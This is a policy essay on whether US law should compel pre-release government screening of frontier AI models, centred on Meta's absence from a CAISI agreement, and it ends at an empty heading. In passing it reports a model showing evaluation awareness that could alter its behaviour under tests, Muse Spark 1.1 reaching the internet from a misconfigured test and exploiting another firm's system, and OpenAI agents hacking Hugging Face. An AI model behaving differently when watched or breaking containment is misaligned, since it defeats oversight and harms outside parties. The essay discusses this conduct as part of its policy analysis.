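# Should Governments Require Pre-Release Screening of AI Developers Outside Voluntary Agreements?

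## What pre-release screening is, and how Meta came to stand outside it

In pre-release screening, a government, or someone acting for it, examines an AI model before the developer makes it available to others. In the United States this work falls mainly to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. A developer may decline or leave an agreement. In June 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was the only major US developer without one.

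Screening concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Such a model will attempt almost anything a user types into it, so its developer cannot list its abilities in advance and has to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Ability and tendency can differ a good deal, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives results for both. In the tests of ability, the model solved 92.9% of a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench at the first attempt, up from 65.4% for the version Meta had released three months earlier. On ExploitGym, a much harder hacking benchmark, it solved 0.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 14.8%. To test tendency, Meta sent the model requests for help with cyber misuse, and 2.8% of them succeeded.

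The difference between what a model can do and what it will do for users comes largely from safeguards, the measures a developer adds to prevent misuse. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and receive, and monitor their accounts. Someone who tests the model only with these safeguards in place learns how well it refuses, but may learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Meta therefore also tested what it calls a "helpful-only" variant, a copy of the model without refusal training, to get an upper bound on its abilities.

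Safeguards around a model depend on the developer keeping control of it, which a developer that releases open weights does not. Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) explains that the weights of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are private, whereas anyone can download and customise those of an open model. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the developer can add a filter the next day or switch the model off. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, and anyone who has one can retrain it to weaken its refusals. An examination meant to influence the release of such a model has to happen before the release.

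### What happens under a CAISI agreement

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation imposed under the guise of national security, but its core work hardly changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI still tests how much frontier models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons.

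Under an agreement, the developer gives CAISI access to a model before its public release, and CAISI may continue assessing it afterward. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* outlines the arrangement. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, for the same reason that Meta builds its helpful-only variant. Evaluators from other parts of the government may also take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes on AI's national security risks. The agreements also provide for testing in classified environments. Companies would probably find this part the hardest to reproduce themselves, since a realistic test of weapons knowledge may need material the government will not release.

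The public record is less clear about what the developer gets in return. NIST mentions information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, expected joint work on testing Microsoft's frontier models, assessing their safeguards and reducing risks to national security and public safety. So a developer can expect to learn about weaknesses from people who know the threats, and it decides for itself what to do about them. NIST mentions no pass mark, certificate or fixed review period in its announcement.

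CAISI has no power to make a developer hand over a model. If its testers find something alarming, it can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but it cannot delay the release. In May 2026 CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware noted, and Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would have provided it.

### From the first agreements to the request to Meta

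OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, with what was then the AI Safety Institute. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Both companies later renegotiated them to fit the priorities of the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. The figure is for evaluations, not models, and NIST did not say how many took place before release.

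Tom's Hardware reported in May that every major US frontier lab was now taking part, although Meta was not on the list. That count was defensible because Meta had only just become competitive again. Its earlier Llama models had fallen behind the rest of the industry, and it had launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs unit, only in April. Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* still rated Muse Spark somewhat below the other companies' frontier models in June.

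On 23 June the New York Times, citing four people who knew of the confidential request, reported that the administration had been pressing Meta by email to submit its models for review. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Meta said that it shared the administration's goals and was working through the details, and that "we hope to sign the agreement soon" (The Straits Times, *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*). The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) called the standoff one of pressure rather than penalty, which seems right because the administration had not stated any consequence for refusing.

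As of early December 2026, more than five months later, there is no public report that Meta has signed a CAISI agreement. An unreported agreement could exist, but CAISI announced its May agreements in a press release, and an agreement with the one remaining major developer would have been bigger news.

Meta and the government stayed in contact over the summer. In early August the White House invited Meta, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and reportedly Google, to discuss new voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). A week later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *The Future is for Everyone* against concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions and called balance of power the foundation of safety. He wanted governments and leading developers to work more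 closely on weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but without delaying new models, according to Sunnetci's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (2026).

He objected to the 30-day review period in the June order, which he considered long at the present pace of development. Instead of a fixed period, he proposed that developers share checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, so that officials could use and test a model before it was finished. Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ* summarises the proposal. Taken at face value, the proposal would give the government earlier access than the order does. His objection to the 30 days does not explain why Meta has no CAISI agreement, though, because the terms that NIST announced in May include no waiting period.

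### What Meta does without an agreement

Meta tests its models under its own rules. In April 2026, together with Muse Spark, it published a new version of its safety policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it introduced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The policy covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. For each area, Meta names specific catastrophic outcomes and the "threat scenarios" that could lead to them.

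The procedure has two stages. Meta's staff first assess the model without mitigations and class it as "high risk" if its capabilities could substantially contribute to any of the scenarios. Meta must then add safeguards and check that they work, and it releases the model only once it judges the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower". Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released in July, went through both stages. Meta could not rule out "high risk" in either the chemical and biological area or cybersecurity. It lowered its risk estimate by relying on refusals and on systems that detect persistent malicious use.

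Outside firms do some of the testing. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, examined the original Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed. This means that the model showed signs of recognising tests as tests, which is a problem if a model then behaves better than it otherwise would. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes a follow-up by the company's researchers, who found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. The security firm Irregular ran cybersecurity tests on Muse Spark 1.1. In one of them, Irregular had misconfigured the test environment, and the model reached the internet and exploited a vulnerability in another company's system. Meta disclosed the incident, and Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta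 says its AI hacked another company's system* describes it.

Meta tests its models before release, and its tests cover much of the same ground as CAISI's. But Meta itself writes the thresholds, chooses the outside testers and rules on the result. Zuckerberg announced in August that Meta's board, instead of the chief executive, would judge whether a new model meets safety criteria the board has approved, which keeps the decision inside the company.

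Meta's position outside pre-release screening matters more now than it did in May because of the models it has released since the summer. In August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer with one graphics card. In mid-October it released two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports that the larger one scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. That was two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Meta now has a frontier model, whatever one made of Muse Spark in the spring. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that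 Meta, in its own assessment, could not rule out "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse of the Wonder models without safeguards, and rated the risk with safeguards as moderate or lower.

The harder case followed within days, when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta describes the 816-billion-parameter model as the most capable US open-weight model to date. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model had extra safety training because its weights are open, and that it met the thresholds for release under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". It also says that the model runs on two desktop Macs and invites developers to train it further. Meta can watch for malicious use on its own servers, as it does with Muse Spark 1.1, but it cannot monitor copies that people run on their own computers.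 If Meta's judgement about this model was wrong, neither Meta nor CAISI can now do much to correct it.

### Outside one agreement, inside another

Meta does accept some voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 it was one of six companies whose leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge of internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The others were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Zuckerberg drafted the text, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch where the signatories agreed to it, but Microsoft did not sign.

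Microsoft is thus a CAISI partner that has not signed the accord, while Meta signed the accord but has no reported agreement with CAISI. Meta also declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. A law for companies "outside voluntary agreements" would apply to different companies depending on which agreement its drafters meant. The CAISI agreement is the relevant one for the US debate because it is the one that gives government testers access to a model before its public release.

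The debate is over whether the law should require a developer that has no agreement with CAISI to submit its frontier models for examination before release and, if so, whether the government should be able to block a release based on the findings. Supporters of voluntary review would leave the choice to the developer and rely on persuasion and the benefits of cooperation to bring it in. Supporters of mandatory review with a power to block would require submission by law and let a public body stop the release of a model it judges too dangerous. Others would impose legal duties such as testing, disclosure and third-party audits, but leave the release decision to the company.

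## The case for keeping government review voluntary

The Trump administration wants government testers to see powerful models early, but it wants developers to remain free to refuse. The best-known advocate of this policy is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks accepts that some models are dangerous. He described Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, as "at the level of a cyber weapon", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He said he was open to evidence of a problem but opposed a "knee-jerk" response. His main objection is to licensing, which would bar developers from releasing a model until a public body approved it.

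### Section 3 of the June order

The main text of the policy is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 3, which covers developers, gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review process.

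The agencies first had to build a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, is only consulted. CAISI tests models for both hacking ability and the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but the benchmark measures only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help make such a weapon.

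A developer can then ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under terms that protect its confidential information and intellectual property. The developer and the government choose the partners together. This is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure use the model on their own defences before attackers can use it against them. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had already done something similar with Mythos, which it held back from the public while it helped affected companies patch their software. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

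Under its final clause, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Sacks overstated this when he wrote that the order "expressly forbids" such a regime. The clause only means that section 3 is not a legal basis for licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, a later president could replace the order, and section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used some of those powers to restrict two Anthropic models. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that wants a binding promise of confidentiality needs a separate contract.

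### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that he called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington. Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that OpenAI supported the draft (*Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*).

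According to a Politico report relayed in Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Sacks warned Trump that voluntary vetting could work as licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose voluntary testing.

The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months. At that rate, if every review took the full period, testers would have about six models under review at any time with a 90-day limit and about two with a 30-day limit. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because laboratories could now take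 part without delaying their releases. He also said the order was meant for models that represent a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not incremental new versions of existing models.

Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, called the revision a "minor win" for the industry in a client briefing on the order (BGR, 2026). He described the signed text as substantially the same as the earlier drafts, and the wording supports him. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, with pushing for the clause on licensing, but Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the same clause from the leaked May draft. The industry therefore gained little from the cancelled ceremony beyond a shorter review.

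### A framework the public cannot read

The agencies finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August, and officials presented it to companies at the White House three days later but did not publish it. A White House official told Axios that the government had no duty to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

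Most public information about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it and then spoke to reporters. According to those cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is now one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. During the 30 days, officials from several agencies review the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, whereas Zuckerberg proposed early checkpoints a week later. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find.

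The framework also limits employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use the model while the government had it. If so, taking part would burden laboratories more than Sacks suggested, since they use their newest models in their own research. The size of that added burden depends on how strict the limits are, which is unclear from the leaks.

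The secrecy has annoyed people who would otherwise be likely to support a voluntary system. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, told Nolan that officials were concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Chilson accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a public-records request for the text. These critics have a point even on the administration's own terms, because a company can hardly volunteer for a scheme whose conditions it has not seen. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies left out of the briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to join.

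### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Meta and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers the training of frontier models as well as their release, but it doesn't give the government access to the models.

The signatories promise four layers of control. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep it from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The accord's text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, adds that over time "it may make sense to codify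 these steps into laws or regulations".

Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. At first it also had no deadlines. On 3 December administration officials met the six companies and announced several, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards are due, and the first board reviews may have little evidence to assess.

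Each company also picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Sacks, the most prominent opponent of licensing, would accept some regulation, and he has set a higher bar for auditors than the accord does. In a September interview he said that the United States should have some standards for transparency and auditing, as long as the auditors were truly independent and had no cosy ties to any AI company, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account. In the same interview he said that companies had a basic obligation to make their products safe, and he agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that they should be liable when they release unsafe technology.

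### Why agreements might work better than a statute

Supporters of voluntary review expect a willing company to show the government more than an unwilling one would. Testers need engineers who will explain odd results, as well as the versions with reduced safeguards that CAISI's partners already provide. A company that had to submit its model by law, and whose launch could be blocked over the findings, would have good reason to let its lawyers decide what to hand over. The government's recent dealings with developers give this argument some support. By August it had worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 and had received a Google cybersecurity model before its release, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

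All of this shows that willing companies cooperate, but not that a legal duty would make them stop. A law could also require extensive testing and access. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked Congress for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for evaluators with the same access inside a company as its employees. Anthropic already works with such evaluators voluntarily. A legal duty could still make companies defensive, but that risk depends mostly on what officials can do with the results.

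A second reason for caution is that the tests still rest on unclear terms. The officials who wrote the August framework had two months, classified information and the industry's cooperation, but they still did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If Congress put those terms into a statute today, developers and regulators would probably spend years in court over their meaning. In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a way around this in which a body modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, would test models at the industry's expense. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, and once the system had proved effective, it could become mandatory for any model distributed in the United States (Fortune, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum*, 2026).

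Hassabis's plan makes voluntary testing a step toward a mandate, which is what Sacks fears. Hassabis also assumes that a law has to wait for good tests, but Congress could require developers to submit their models and let CAISI choose the tests and change them as the science improves. Immature tests are a much better reason to stop a regulator from blocking a release because of a test score than to delay the law.

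Governments and developers can also change voluntary agreements quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs after the administration changed its priorities. The government cut the review period by two-thirds in twelve days, and in August officials were already considering adding open-weight models, which they had exempted. Congress rarely moves that fast, and a statute that suited the models of 2026 might be a poor fit by 2028.

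But the review period shrank over twelve days that began with a few phone calls to the president. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who favour a voluntary process, argue that policy made this way depends on whoever spoke to Trump last, and that stability will have to come from Congress. They also warned those who had celebrated the cancelled signing that, without a settled process, the government would still get access to models, through back channels and on terms that change from case to case. After a serious AI-enabled cyberattack, they said, a White House under pressure would improvise much harsher rules. Their argument strongly supports the June order over no order, but it gives less support to choosing an order over a statute.

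Sacks's main concern is that a government veto could be abused. On a podcast in November, days after the Democrats won control of Congress, he predicted a federal AI department that would have to approve every frontier model. "You can't get a model released unless you address their concerns", he said, and he expected those concerns to include misinformation and dissenting opinions (Freedom Bunker, *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet*, 2026). He thinks officials with the power to block dangerous models would soon use it to shape what models tell people. The White House science office similarly said in June that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

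Part of Sacks's prediction is close to what some politicians want. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order shutdowns. His plan concerned safety, though, and the censorship is Sacks's own extrapolation. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a narrower power to block models that the government considers unsafe, with a right for companies to challenge the decision in federal court. Judges would catch some abuses, but they would be slow to catch a regulator who keeps asking for changes without ever formally refusing a release, and a developer in a hurry might give in before any court heard the case. This danger is a good reason to define the grounds for a veto narrowly, or to do without one. It is a much weaker argument against a law that requires developers to submit models for testing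 but lets them decide whether to release them.

Sacks also says that regulation would concentrate the industry. He accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. He calls frontier AI "too powerful to centralize" and says that a "DMV for AI", named after the state offices that issue driving licences, would create long waits and help China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that large restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, and that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Amodei says that many of the rules he has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. The voluntary framework has a similar problem. Smaller laboratories told Nolan that they feared it would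 steer customers towards "government-approved" models from the few companies included.

### How a holdout is supposed to come in

A voluntary system needs a way to attract companies like Meta. The most direct incentive is government testers' help in finding and fixing a model's weaknesses. In June, after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the government worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they returned to the market. Meta has its own security staff and hires outside testers, so it may value this help less than a smaller company would.

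Customers could add to the pressure on developers to cooperate. Frazier and Rozenshtein expect large companies and operators of critical infrastructure to hesitate over models that might expose them to serious risks, and a government review could reassure them. The June order also directs agencies to bring AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate, to federal bodies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities, which gives developers that want this business a reason to cooperate. But the order doesn't make review a condition of government contracts, and without a certificate from CAISI a developer has little to show a buyer. As long as the framework stays secret, customers will struggle to tell which models have been reviewed under it.

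The remaining reason to volunteer is the threat of legislation. Companies that expect a law may volunteer hoping to make it unnecessary or to influence its contents, and they can see from the accord's sentence about codification that a law is possible. The administration would struggle to make this threat because it has promised the industry no licensing. The incoming Congress can make it more credibly, although Trump could veto a bill.

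These inducements have had some effect on Meta. It attended the August meeting, where, according to Nolan, the companies agreed to the proposed arrangement, and it signed the accord in September. Neither step obliges it to hand over any particular model, and the framework would not have covered Muse Spark Open because it exempts open weights. Amodei, who also signed the accord and welcomes such initiatives, argues that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. If he is right, the public is still exposed even when every major developer but one joins a voluntary scheme.

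## The case for a legal duty to submit models before release

Amodei's worry about one company going back on its word is one of several arguments for making screening compulsory. The most basic is that a model can harm companies that had no say in how its developer tested or contained it, as happened in two incidents. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. That incident prompted some of the bills now in Congress, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In the other, Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness in an outside company's system while Irregular was testing the model.

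A developer earns the revenue from an early release, while much of the harm from a mistake falls on outsiders, such as a hospital whose records an attacker locks with the model's help. Even a conscientious company will therefore tend to take more risk than those outsiders would accept. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who is drafting one of the bills, rejects self-regulation in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception."

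The case for screening models before release is strongest for catastrophes. For ordinary harms, courts could instead make developers pay for the damage afterwards, which would give a company as rich as Meta a strong reason to be careful. Liability works less well when the damage exceeds what the developer owns, or when nobody can show which model an attacker used.

However, the incident with Muse Spark 1.1 happened during testing, so a review that starts when the developer is ready to release would come too late to prevent a similar one. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies saw this problem. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), it asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

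### Why one holdout matters

Supporters of a duty also argue that the least careful developer largely determines how much risk the public faces. Suppose six developers each release a model, and five of the models have a 1% chance of enabling a catastrophe while the sixth has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14%. Halving the sixth model's risk would reduce the total to below 10%, while halving the risk of all five others would reduce it only to about 12%. In practice the gap is probably wider, because attackers can choose whichever model helps them most.

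Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, applied this reasoning to the independent monitors that some AI companies had offered to admit. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wanted a law to require them of "all companies, not simply those who agree to do so".

The argument depends on the holdout having a capable model. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 was far behind GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, so an attacker had little reason to prefer Meta's model for difficult hacking. That is less reassuring now that Meta has newer models. The least careful developer may also be abroad, beyond the reach of American law. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who sponsored one of the main screening bills, has a companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, that would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal devices, but everyone else could still download them.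 A US duty would be worthwhile because it would reduce the risk from American holdouts, but it would not make developers abroad more careful.

The third argument is that some releases are permanent. A needless review delays the developer and its customers by some weeks, whereas a mistaken release of open weights leaves copies in circulation for good. It makes sense to put more effort into avoiding the error that can't be corrected. This argument applies fully to Muse Spark Open but much less to a closed model, which its developer can withdraw. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts how Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off public access in June when export controls required it. An attacker can still do damage before a withdrawal, but officials can act to prevent more. The administration's August framework exempts open-weight models, for which this argument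 is strongest.

Finally, a common rule would keep careful companies from losing business because they are careful. A developer that lends the government its model for 30 days before release loses a month of sales to any competitor that does not. At a technology summit on 8 October, Schiff called this a collective action problem and said that companies that put safety first risked falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Making every developer wait would remove the advantage of refusing. This is a good argument for some binding rule, but compulsory audits of every developer would also serve the purpose.

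Gottheimer accepts that private testing organisations can help developers, but he told an event on 17 November that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, MeriTalk reported. The point about clearances is hard to dispute where a test relies on classified knowledge of weapons. It matters less for testing whether a model obeys its developer or hides what it is doing, which outside researchers already study.

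### What Amodei and OpenAI have asked for

Two of the companies that such a law would bind have asked for one. Amodei responded to the June executive order by proposing mandatory third-party testing, according to Lau and colleagues. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that in September Amodei asked all frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators like Anthropic's own, who were to have desks, access badges and company laptops.

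In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei went well beyond testing and called for mandatory risk assessments and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, although he opposes a general pause. Much of this would apply before a company had anything to release. If the greatest danger comes from models that help to build their successors, a duty that begins at public release would not cover it. Anthropic's draft bill, which its representatives took to Congress in October, is more cautious and would let only a federal judge suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

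OpenAI published its requests to Congress on 9 September. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and compulsory monitoring for misalignment, or behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. OpenAI also wanted "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", which are tests that a model must go through before its developer may put it to use.

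Calling for a "gate" does not settle who tests the model or who decides whether it has passed. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in June, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the blueprint relied on private assessors, most of whom did not yet exist. The institute thought government testers might be faster and more independent, since there were only about five frontier laboratories to examine. It also warned that a gate constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. Reviews could therefore be cursory even under a strict law if Congress did not fund better ones.

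### Notification, testing and approval

"Mandatory screening" can refer to three different duties, and people who support one of them often find themselves defending another.

A duty to notify requires a company to tell the authorities when, for example, it has trained a powerful model or a model has escaped its controls. OpenAI's September list included prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. Notification takes little time or money, but officials learn only what the company knows and chooses to report accurately.

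A duty to be tested requires a company to hand over its model for outside examination, but the company may still release the model whatever the examiners find. Such a duty would require Meta to give the access that CAISI's partners give voluntarily. Officials who found a serious danger could warn hospitals and utilities, argue with the company, or use any other legal powers they had.

A duty to obtain approval is licensing, which Sacks opposes. Some bills instead let an official block a release without requiring approval for every model. An official who objects can stop a release under either arrangement. If no official acts, the developer can release the model under these bills but not under licensing.

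The arguments for a legal duty differ in which version they support. The harm to outsiders and the influence of the least careful developer justify at least mandatory testing, because officials cannot rely on the account that a developer outside the voluntary agreements gives of its own model. Testing without the power to stop a release is reasonable for closed models, which a developer can still correct after release. It is a poor choice for open-weight models, because a warning just before publication is of little use if the company may ignore it. The argument from competition supports any of the three duties, as long as the duty covers every developer.

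### From the 2023 proposals to the 2025 bill

Licensing was a respectable idea in the industry as recently as 2023. That year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful frontier models while governments were preparing the first AI Safety Summit. The federal government later turned against regulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier models.

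In December 2024, a group of U.S. senators that included Angus King and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill to set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would have evaluated models for national security risks, and the bill would have banned deployment of risky ones, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill lapsed without becoming law.

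In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the U.S. Congress. It applied to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which only very large training runs reach. As introduced, the bill gave the Energy Department 90 days to start a classified testing programme, in which red teams as skilled as real adversaries would attack systems to find their weaknesses. Developers would have had to supply whatever the programme requested, including code, training data and model weights. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the penalty for deploying a system without complying as at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a year of noncompliance would cost $365 million, which Meta could afford.

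According to Legisletter's summary, the bill required developers to take part in the programme and hand over their materials, but the summary mentions no score that a model had to reach. That is a duty to be tested, backed by a ban for those who refuse, though Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* called the scheme "pre-market approvals". The bill deferred the choice of a permanent system, giving the energy secretary up to 360 days from enactment to recommend one to Congress based on the test results. This sequence has much to recommend it, because Congress would have learned what the tests could find before deciding whether to let officials block a model.

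### The three bills of late 2026

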